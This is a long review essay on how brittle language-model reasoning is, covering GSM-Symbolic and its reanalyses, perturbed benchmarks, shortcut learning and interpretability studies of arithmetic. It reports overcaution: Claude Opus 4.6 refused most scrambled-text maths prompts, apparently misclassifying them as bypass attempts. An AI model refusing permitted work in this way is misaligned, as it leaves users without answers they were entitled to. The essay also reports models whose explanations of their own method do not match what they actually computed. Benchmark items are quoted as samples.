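The dispute began with *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple that turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school word problems, into templates. In one question, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls were in the tube. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each number a range, and sets conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a whole number.

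Software filled in each template 50 times. One version of the toy question has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total. The method is still to add the first three numbers and subtract their sum from the total.

The researchers gave the 5,000 variants to 25 models, most of them small and open, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Of these models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the 100 originals. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%, while Phi-3.5-mini's fell from 88.0% to 82.1% and Gemma 7B's from 50.0% to 25.6%. Scores also varied between sets of 100 variants, by around 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

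Other variants added conditions to the question. A problem about the price of a phone call, for example, gained a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. With two extra conditions, Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1% to 44.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%, but the reasoning model o1-preview did no worse. These drops are weak evidence of bad reasoning, because longer problems have more steps at which a model can make a mistake.

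A separate test, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and the reasoning model o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. On this test, scores fell to 77.4% for o1-preview, 63.1% for GPT-4o and 18.0% for Phi-3-mini.

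Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

### How much variation should chance produce?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov soon objected to the statistics, arguing that scores would vary between sets of 100 questions even if nothing were wrong with a model's reasoning. If a model has an 82% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.82 × 0.18), or about 3.8. Across 50 such sets, the best and worst scores would typically be about 17 points apart, so the 15-point range for Phi-3.5-mini is not surprising.

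Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the toy template could not generate the original question. The original total of 62 is below the template's range of 100 to 500, and the original answer of 14 is below its range of 85 to 200. Larger numbers make arithmetic errors more likely. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. That gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points. Both estimates come from a single template.

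In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that a pupil who understands a question gets it right every time, whatever the names are, rather than having an 82% chance of doing so. Any variation between versions therefore counts against a model.

This is a reasonable definition of perfect reliability, but it cannot support the claim about pattern matching, because a model that reasons soundly but sometimes makes mistakes would also fail to meet it.

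### The 2026 reanalysis

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the 25 models. They left out the four OpenAI models, largely because of cost, and one Phi model that they could not get to work.

Their main point is that the 50 variants of a question are not independent evidence, just as the four versions of a question in Humanity's First Exam are not. They therefore used a mixed model, a statistical method that gives each template its own level of difficulty:

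log(p / (1 − p)) = a + d + b × v

Here p is the chance of a right answer, a is the language model's general level, and d measures how easy that template is for it. v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, so b measures how much harder or easier the variants are after accounting for the template's difficulty. The researchers treated d as a random effect, which means they treated the 100 templates as a sample of all the questions someone might have chosen. To see how much b depended on the choice of templates, they recalculated it for 2,000 random resamples of them.

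The drop was statistically significant in only eight of the 20 models. Even if the variants had made no difference to any model, about one of the 20 tests would have been significant by chance. After a correction for multiple tests, only the drop for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, remained significant.

A non-significant result does not rule out a drop, because with only 100 original questions the test could easily miss a drop of several points. In the new run, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. This agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions. If the variants were slightly harder than the originals, nearly every model would do worse on them.

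The largest drop in the original study, 24.4 points for Gemma 7B, was only 0.3 points in the new run. Długosz and colleagues suspect that such differences come mainly from changes in the published versions of the models, but a copying error may be more likely in this case. The original table lists identical scores and standard deviations on the variants for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version, and does the same for four other pairs of models. In the new run, the two models in each pair had different scores.

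### What larger numbers explain

The reanalysis confirmed that the variants tend to have larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple team had written that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all its whole numbers. The sum is 5.1 for the original toy question, which has 31, 8, 9 and 62, and 7.4 for the version with 71, 47, 30 and 238. They then included this sum in the mixed model to see whether the variants were still harder than originals with numbers of similar size.

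The table shows the eight models whose drop was significant before any correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Drop still significant after allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | No |
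| Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | 31.0% | 22.8% | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | No |

Even phi-2's large drop may come mostly from arithmetic. When the researchers asked it to write a short program and let the computer do the sums, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. Number size is a crude measure of arithmetic difficulty because it ignores fractions and carrying, so it could have missed some of that difficulty.

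Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B fit Apple's explanation better. Their scores dropped significantly on the variants only with the original prompt, which uses the standard worked examples for GSM8K, and number size had no significant effect with that prompt. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the examples, the gap between scores on the original problems and the variants shrank. The researchers could find no explanation except that the two models were repeating patterns from training, although they acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to format is also possible.

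Arithmetic errors are not always easy to separate from reasoning errors. One model answered the toy question by adding 71, 47 and 30, and made an arithmetic error by getting 158 instead of 148. It then made a reasoning error by subtracting the total, 238, from that partial sum. It got −80 and concluded that the question contained an error.

The reanalysis covered only the variants with new names and numbers, not those with irrelevant clauses, which produced the largest drops. It included no models with more than 27 billion parameters (the weights in a model's network) and none newer than those in the original study.

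### Were the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, retests the effect of adding irrelevant clauses to questions. Apple never released its own set of such questions, so the retest, in March 2026, used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 added an irrelevant clause to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, which produced 945 usable questions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered these, and their accuracy fell sharply, much as in the original study.

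However, many of the clauses affected the answer. One was that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which would change his total. GPT-5.5 checked all 945 clauses and classified only 117 as irrelevant, such as a remark about unpaid leave in an earlier month. On those 117, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

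GPT-4o, which was in the original Apple study, also had no clear drop on the filtered questions. The improvement therefore came from changing the questions and is weak evidence of progress since 2024, though the post uses it to argue that the Apple results no longer describe the best models.

The filter may also have made the test too easy. A clause that misleads one language model may look relevant to another, so GPT-5.5 could have removed the irrelevant clauses that were likely to mislead. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. The result held with either set of clauses, but human judges would have been a better check.

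Some of Apple's published examples are fairer than others. One asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to give some of each away. A reader could easily take the "if" to mean that the donated food should be subtracted, as both o1 models did. Another asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is hard to defend as a sensible reading. It is impossible to tell how much of the original drop came from each kind of question without Apple's full set.

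### When the old method stops working

A model can pass a renumbering test by applying a memorised method without checking whether it fits, because the same method still works with the new numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. Twelve PhD students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of American school competition problems, in two ways. The simple edit changes the answer but not the method, while the hard edit, though also small, makes the original method fail.

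In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting together. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the first and third must each have been sitting next to the second. The three must still be neighbours, and the second presenter must be the middle one, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36.

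| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The three reasoning models, at the top of the table, lost almost nothing on the simple edits. All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard edits. But those edits were designed to make the problems harder, so a model could fail simply because the mathematics was too difficult for it.

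To separate memorisation from ordinary difficulty, the researchers read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, such as keeping an assumption from the original problem. On the round-table question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong in half of 20 runs, and 30% of those errors came from treating the new condition as the old one and answering 1/12. These samples are tiny, but they suggest ordinary difficulty caused more of the errors than memorisation.

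Difficulty does not explain one of o1-mini's mistakes. The original problem asked for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation, while the edited one used a harder equation and asked only for the smallest. In five runs out of 20, o1-mini correctly found the solutions 10 and 13 but gave both as its answer. The prompt did not contain the original problem, so the model had apparently learned the original request in training.

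Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example. On the hard versions, this corrected many wrong answers but made many right answers wrong, and most models gained less than 5 points overall.

MetaMath 13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, showed the clearest sign of plain memorisation. It solved 32.3% of the original problems taken from MATH's public training questions but only 5.2% of those taken from the test questions. After simple edits to the training problems, its score on them fell to 7.3%.

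### A problem about sisters

A very short problem can avoid some of these complications. Suppose Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does each of her brothers have? The answer is three, because Alice is also their sister, but a model that just repeats the number of sisters given in the question will answer two. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reported that problems like this caused a "dramatic breakdown" in the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

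The sums are trivial, so hard arithmetic cannot explain the failures. The researchers also gave the models control problems of a similar form and concluded that the models had not failed because they misread the sentences or numbers. The failures are therefore better evidence of faulty reasoning than a drop on GSM-Symbolic, where the variants also had larger numbers. But GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had no reasoning mode, and the study appeared before OpenAI released o1, so it cannot show whether reasoning models make the same mistake.

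### Scrambled text and refusals

Rewording can also make a problem hard to read, as the typos and stray spaces in *Brittlebench* did. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) went much further, altering problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition, in 13 ways that leave the mathematics unchanged. Some changes are mild, such as putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the letters of every word, interleave the letters of two problems, or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt includes instructions for undoing every change except "not not".

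Across the 13 alterations, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average fall was up to 54% for the five open-weight models, all of them reasoning models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Some of these scored zero on particular alterations.

Much of that loss occurs because the models fail to read the problem. All the models did fairly well when the alteration changed whole words, but the open-weight ones did badly when it broke words into letters. A token usually covers several letters, so a grid of single characters is a very unfamiliar input. On the same 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

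Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, about as much as the weakest open-weight models, but for a different reason. It refused to answer most of the prompts with rearranged characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its restrictions. A refusal leaves the problem unsolved, but it is not a reasoning error. Excluding the refusals would not give a fair score either, because the prompts Claude accepted were mostly the easier ones to read.

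The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached the 32,000-token limit. One small model, Nemotron 7B, wrote an average of 27,000 tokens when the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, and solved none of the problems. Some of its attempts may have reached the limit before it had decoded the question.

In a further experiment with no text to decode, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems in one prompt and marked only the last answer. All the open-weight models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the commercial models lost less accuracy. Measurements inside some of the open models showed that 10% to 16.5% of their attention (the weight a model places on earlier text) still went to the earlier problems while they worked on the last one. This drop in accuracy is better evidence of a weakness in reasoning than the results with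 scrambled text, and it resembles the decline Sinha and colleagues found over long conversations.

### Which models does the original claim fit?

The claim that changing the numbers in a problem exposes a lack of reasoning fits a few small open models from 2024 or earlier. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B are the best candidates in the reanalysis, and MetaMath 13B clearly relied on memorisation. The claim never fitted the strongest models well. GPT-4o scored a tenth of a point lower on Apple's renumbered questions than on the originals, and o1-mini scored slightly higher.

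None of these studies is evidence that the claim applies to the leading models of late 2026. Repeating the test on those models would show little, because Apple has published the renumbered questions and they may now be in the training data.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a model sometimes applies a remembered method, or answers a remembered request, without checking that it fits the problem. Some of o1-mini's errors in *MATH-Perturb* are of this kind, and models from 2026 made the same kind of error on altered riddles when they had only one sentence to explain their answer. The *MATH-Perturb* results stop in early 2025, so they do not show how often the newest reasoning models still make such errors in mathematics.

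## Why do models take shortcuts?

Training rewards a model for correct predictions, however it reaches them. A model that adds whenever a question contains the word "more" will often be right, so training strengthens that habit along with better ones. This explains how shortcuts can arise, but not why a model would use one when it could reason through the problem instead. Researchers have looked for the answer in the training data and in the models' internal calculations.

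### Shortcuts from predicting text

In pre-training, any cue that makes the next token easier to predict reduces the model's error, even if the cue has no logical connection to the task. In *Embers of autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues used this fact to predict where models would fail. Since models are trained mostly to predict internet text, they expected that models should do better on tasks that are common in that text. Models should also do better when the right answer is itself a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

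A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "dog" becomes "qbt". The decoding steps are the same for a likely sentence as for an unlikely one, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. GPT-4 also did better on a common version of a task than on a rare one. It translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare form.

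The researchers compare these errors to human back pain, which may come partly from walking upright with a spine that evolved for four legs. The results closely match what the theory predicted. However, the researchers did not test a model trained on a different objective, so the link to training is still an inference. Favouring likely text can also be sensible, as when a reader guesses a smudged letter from the rest of the word. It becomes a fault when the model's guess overrides letters it could have decoded.

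Most of these experiments used no chain-of-thought. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of them with the reasoning model o1-preview, and the gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. The model correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters, a much rarer task, 99.9% of the time. A gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

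o1-preview's accuracy on the cipher still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also generally used more tokens on unlikely answers. Training for reasoning had therefore reduced the effect but not removed it. These results are from 2024 and do not show how strong the effect is in the reasoning models of late 2026.

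### Learning to skip a step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small models from scratch, which let them control everything in the training data. Each example was a calculation with one intermediate step:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock, and −1 becomes 96. A trained model writes the middle step and then the answer. It can get the answer by subtracting 19 from the 18 it has just written, or it can ignore that step and do the whole calculation from the original problem. To find out which it was doing, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

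The researchers also put errors in the training data. In one experiment, about 10% of the middle steps and 1% of the problems contained a wrong number, but the final answers stayed correct. A model that relies on the middle step can then predict about 90% of the answers, while one that works from the problem can predict about 99%. The model first learned to use the step and reached 90%, then later switched to skipping it and reached 99%. In between, it became very uncertain whenever the problem and the step didn't match. When the researchers swapped the two error rates, so that the steps were more reliable than the problems, the model kept using the step.

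The model also used the step when the data contained no errors, although skipping it would have predicted the answers equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, because using the step leaves one operation to do, while skipping it leaves two. To test this, they added a third operation to the problem, which made skipping harder. Models then tolerated more errors in the steps before starting to skip them.

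This is strong evidence of a cause, because when the researchers changed the data, the model's method changed too. But the main model had only three layers and did only modular arithmetic, and its final method sometimes varied between runs with the same error rates. Skipping the step took more calculation and gave more right answers, so here too it was not a careless guess, although it made the written step useless as an explanation.

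A further experiment used problems that offered a real shortcut. They had the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, modulo 38, so when c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are. The researchers also counted 2 and 19 as shortcut values of c. Their measures suggested that the middle step had less influence on the answer in these problems, and they concluded that shortcuts encourage models to skip steps.

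The measures cannot support that conclusion. Anything multiplied by 0 is 0, so when c is 0, changing the middle step won't change the answer, even for a model that always uses that step. When c is 19, half of all random changes to that step leave the correct answer the same. If the three shortcut values are equally common, a model that never skips a step would keep its answer about 52% of the time on the shortcut problems and about 8% of the time on the full set. The paper's other measures have the same flaw. A shortcut may well encourage skipping, but the experiment with errors in the data is much better evidence about how skipping arises.

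### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzle

Training data can also leave a model with a method that works only on familiar kinds of problems. Bhatia (2026) illustrates this in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He trained a small language model on a million solutions, all generated by a conventional algorithm from randomly scrambled boards.

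On 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, the model played exactly the algorithm's moves, and it solved two of the other four by a different route. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

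Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably had no puzzle that started so close. But every solution in it passed through a board one move from the end, so the model learned to make that last move, though always after a long list of earlier ones. It apparently did not learn that the same board needs the same move when the puzzle starts there.

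This is clearly an out-of-distribution failure. But Bhatia examined only the moves and their probabilities, so the results don't show what rule the model had learned or whether that rule was a shortcut.

### Mental arithmetic inside a model

To find the rule itself, researchers have to examine the network. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for short sums in four open models. They ran a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the activity of one part of the network with its activity on a different sum, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the right answers. (A neuron is one of the simple units that make up the network.)

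Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single neuron computes that 226 − 68 is 158, but the neurons' small contributions together make 158 the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

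To check that the neurons produced the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 66% on sums to which that heuristic applied, and fell less on other sums. Switching off neurons from several of the heuristics relevant to a sum lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

In a sample of 50 sums the model got right and 50 it got wrong, the heuristic neurons that matched the wrong ones gave the correct answer slightly too little support. The mistakes did not come from missing heuristics, since the sums it got wrong matched slightly more heuristic neurons on average than the sums it got right.

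Nikankin and colleagues identified the patterns by eye, in models that answered without writing out any steps. These models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard for them to work digit by digit as people do on paper. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads one digit at a time might use a different method.

### 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features influenced one another. On 36 + 59, the model worked along two paths at once:

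- *The approximate path* estimated the size of the answer. It treated the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrived at a total near 92.
- *The exact path* dealt with the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model combined the two and answered 95. When the researchers asked how, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign that it had done this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method, at least for sums it does without writing anything down.

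The model also used the exact path in text that did not look like arithmetic, which suggests that the path was a general piece of arithmetic and not just a memory of one sum. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

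Lindsey and colleagues' tracing gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. However, they checked the main effects by changing features in the original model.

### When do heuristics amount to an algorithm?

The method for 36 + 59 could be exact, although the word "heuristic" suggests an unreliable one. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. If the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, as 92 is here, then the last digit determines the answer, and the two paths together are a correct algorithm for addition. If the estimate is sometimes further off, the model will sometimes be wrong by ten. The method is reliable if its parts are accurate enough in every case, whether or not they resemble the method taught at school, which itself relies on a memorised table of one-digit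 sums.

A set of heuristics that covers every case in a fixed range gives the same answers as an algorithm, so no test within that range could tell them apart. For whole numbers below 1,000, a tester could try all one million pairs and still not know which one a model was using.

Schoolbook addition applies the same few rules to numbers of any length, while a neuron that recognises results between 150 and 180 doesn't help a model add ten-digit numbers. There are far too many pairs of ten-digit numbers to test, so confidence that a model can add them has to come from understanding its method. Nikankin and colleagues think heuristics could be enough to predict the legal moves in a board game, but are unlikely to cover every possible sum.

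Gaps can also occur inside the range. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small model built for five-digit addition that failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, in which a single carry runs through several digits. Randomly chosen sums rarely involve such a carry, so the model could get an excellent score on an ordinary test despite this fault.

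Heuristics that look separate may also be parts of a single method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm, which works like moving a clock's hand four hours forward from ten to reach two. A number's position around the coil can represent its last digit, and its position along the coil's length can represent its size. A researcher who examined such a system one neuron at a time might see separate rules for last digits and ranges. Nikankin and colleagues discuss earlier evidence of similar repeating patterns and argue that these patterns are only part of a larger collection of heuristics. The two accounts may be compatible, but neither study settles how much of a model's arithmetic each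 account explains.

### Does the model form the middle fact?

A model can take a different kind of shortcut when it recalls facts. It could correctly complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also get the same answer by going straight from Dallas to Austin, because the two names often appear together in its training data.

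One way to tell reasoning from shortcuts is to ask questions for which a shortcut is unlikely to exist. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate answer is 1984 and the final answer is the United States, but a model could guess the country just because Johansson is American. The researchers therefore kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded answers that a model could guess without seeing the subject. They then measured how often a model that knew both facts separately could combine them without writing down the intermediate answer.

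The best of 41 models succeeded on more than 80% of questions when the middle fact was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. The country figure is less certain, because only 166 of the 7,232 questions had a country as the middle fact, while 6,975 had a year. With chain-of-thought, scores were much higher and varied less with the type of fact. The study also found that 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to shortcuts, so earlier results probably overestimated this ability. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

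A second approach uses a technique called Patchscopes to look for the middle fact inside the network. As *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) explains, the researcher copies the model's internal state at one word and one layer, inserts it into a different prompt in place of a placeholder word, and lets the model continue. If the internal state copied from "the state containing Dallas" makes the model write about Texas, the model had already identified Texas at that point. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) used this method and found the middle fact in the early layers.

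A model can also make an error because it finds the middle fact too late. It has a fixed number of layers, so it must find that fact early enough for the later layers to look up the answer. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), attributes many failures to this delay. Researchers corrected some of them by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and running the calculation again. In these cases the model was combining the facts but ran out of layers, rather than taking a shortcut.

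A model may identify an intermediate fact without using it to reach its answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". On average, they found substantial evidence for the first step, identifying the singer (Stevie Wonder), but only moderate evidence for the second, using his identity to find his mother.

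The best test is to change the middle fact and see whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas in the Dallas prompt and activated the features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, so the middle fact was influencing the answer. The tracing also showed a shortcut operating alongside the two steps, so a model may reason and take a shortcut at the same time on a single question.

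How much a model relies on shortcuts rather than combining facts probably depends on its training data. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained from scratch first memorised answers and only much later began to combine facts. They began sooner when the data contained more examples of combined facts. Ordinary text often contains too few such examples, which may be one reason large models still rely on direct associations. Most of this evidence comes from small models and artificial facts, so the explanation is plausible but not established for commercial models.

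### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning rewards solving problems and not just imitating text, but it may not remove shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewards based only on the final answer let shortcuts persist whenever they produce right answers.

The argument holds only when the shortcut works on every training problem. If the shortcut gives wrong answers on some problems, it earns less reward than sound reasoning. If it fails on only one problem in a hundred, the difference in reward is small, and training may take a long time to remove the habit. The choice of problems therefore matters as much as the reward. Cao and colleagues did not test the argument, and the experiments by Wang and colleagues involved no reinforcement learning. The strong results of o1-preview on rare tasks suggest that training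 for reasoning can weaken some habits learned from text.

### Training that penalises shortcuts

Cao and colleagues developed and tested a method for discouraging shortcuts. For each training example, the method computes a gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's weights. It compares this change with the one that would improve the model's results on a separate set of examples where the shortcut does not work. It treats an example as suspect if the two changes point in different directions, or if most of the example's change comes from the final answer and little from the steps before it. For suspect examples, the method reduces their influence on training and removes part of the change they would produce.

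In one task, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. The shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5, which gives the wrong answer for 7 + 1. In training, 70% of the data followed this shortcut. On test cases where the shortcut was wrong, a model trained the ordinary way was right 3.2% of the time, while one trained with the new method was right 95.8% of the time. Averaged over three tasks, the new method raised accuracy on such cases from 19.4% to 87.9%.

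The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's comparison of settings gives only 74.2% for what appears to be the same combination. The training data may also have made the problem unusual. If the shortcut determined the labels in 70% of the examples, as the description suggests, many of those labels were wrong, and the method was partly correcting bad data. In ordinary training, a shortcut is hard to detect because it gives the right answers.

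The model was also tiny, with 3.2 million parameters and 2,000 training examples per task, and all three tasks were artificial. The method would be hard to use on a large model, mainly because it requires a separate set of examples on which shortcuts fail, and developers often do not know which shortcuts a large model has learned.

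## Does chain-of-thought make reasoning less brittle?

Chain-of-thought makes models more accurate on many problems, but higher accuracy does not always mean less brittleness. Suppose typing errors lower a model's score from 80% to 70%. If chain-of-thought raises both scores by 10 points, the model is better at the task, but typing errors still lower its score by 10 points.

The effect also depends on whether the steps come from prompting or training. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step helps mainly with mathematics and formal logic, and does little for most kinds of brittleness. Training a model to reason has a larger effect, though not on every task. Either can make a model worse at following simple instructions about how to format its answer.

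### Why written steps can help

Suppose a shop has 48 boxes of 12 pens, sells a third of the pens and then receives 75 more. A model that has to answer at once must multiply, find a third, subtract and add before it produces the first digit. It has a fixed number of layers for this, and each layer can use only what the earlier layers have worked out. A model that writes its steps can do one operation at a time:

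48 × 12 = 576
576 ÷ 3 = 192
576 − 192 = 384
384 + 75 = 459

Each result becomes part of the input, so the model can run through all its layers again with 576 available. It can also copy that number in the third line without multiplying again. But the steps also carry errors forward. If the model writes 567 in the first line and does everything else correctly, it will answer 453.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested this explanation on three ordinary models from 2024. It draws on a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that a network with a given number of layers cannot carry out certain chains of dependent steps without writing anything down. The theorem guarantees failure only for prompts far longer than any real one (for these models, the number of tokens would have more than 10³⁴ digits), so it motivates the explanation but can't be used to predict failures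 on real prompts.

The experiment compared short direct answers with chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and MATH, but by only 0 to 5 points on MMLU and ARC, two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. The models may have seen the ARC questions in training, which would leave chain-of-thought little to add. Direct answers became less accurate as questions required more steps that depended on earlier ones, while accuracy with chain-of-thought hardly changed. Results for programming were inconsistent, as the largest model gained 23 points with chain-of-thought and the smallest lost 29.

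This fits the history of chain-of-thought, whose early success came largely from mathematics, as in Wei and colleagues' 2022 tests on school word problems. In 2024, *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, covered more than 100 papers and 20 datasets. Kurtulush summarises it as finding that chain-of-thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Even on MMLU, 95% of the gain came from questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's response.

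### What a step-by-step prompt still adds

Many newer models write out their steps without being asked, because their training data contain many worked solutions. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether models specialised in reasoning still benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, and that its required format may hinder them.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of chain-of-thought against two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the reply themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

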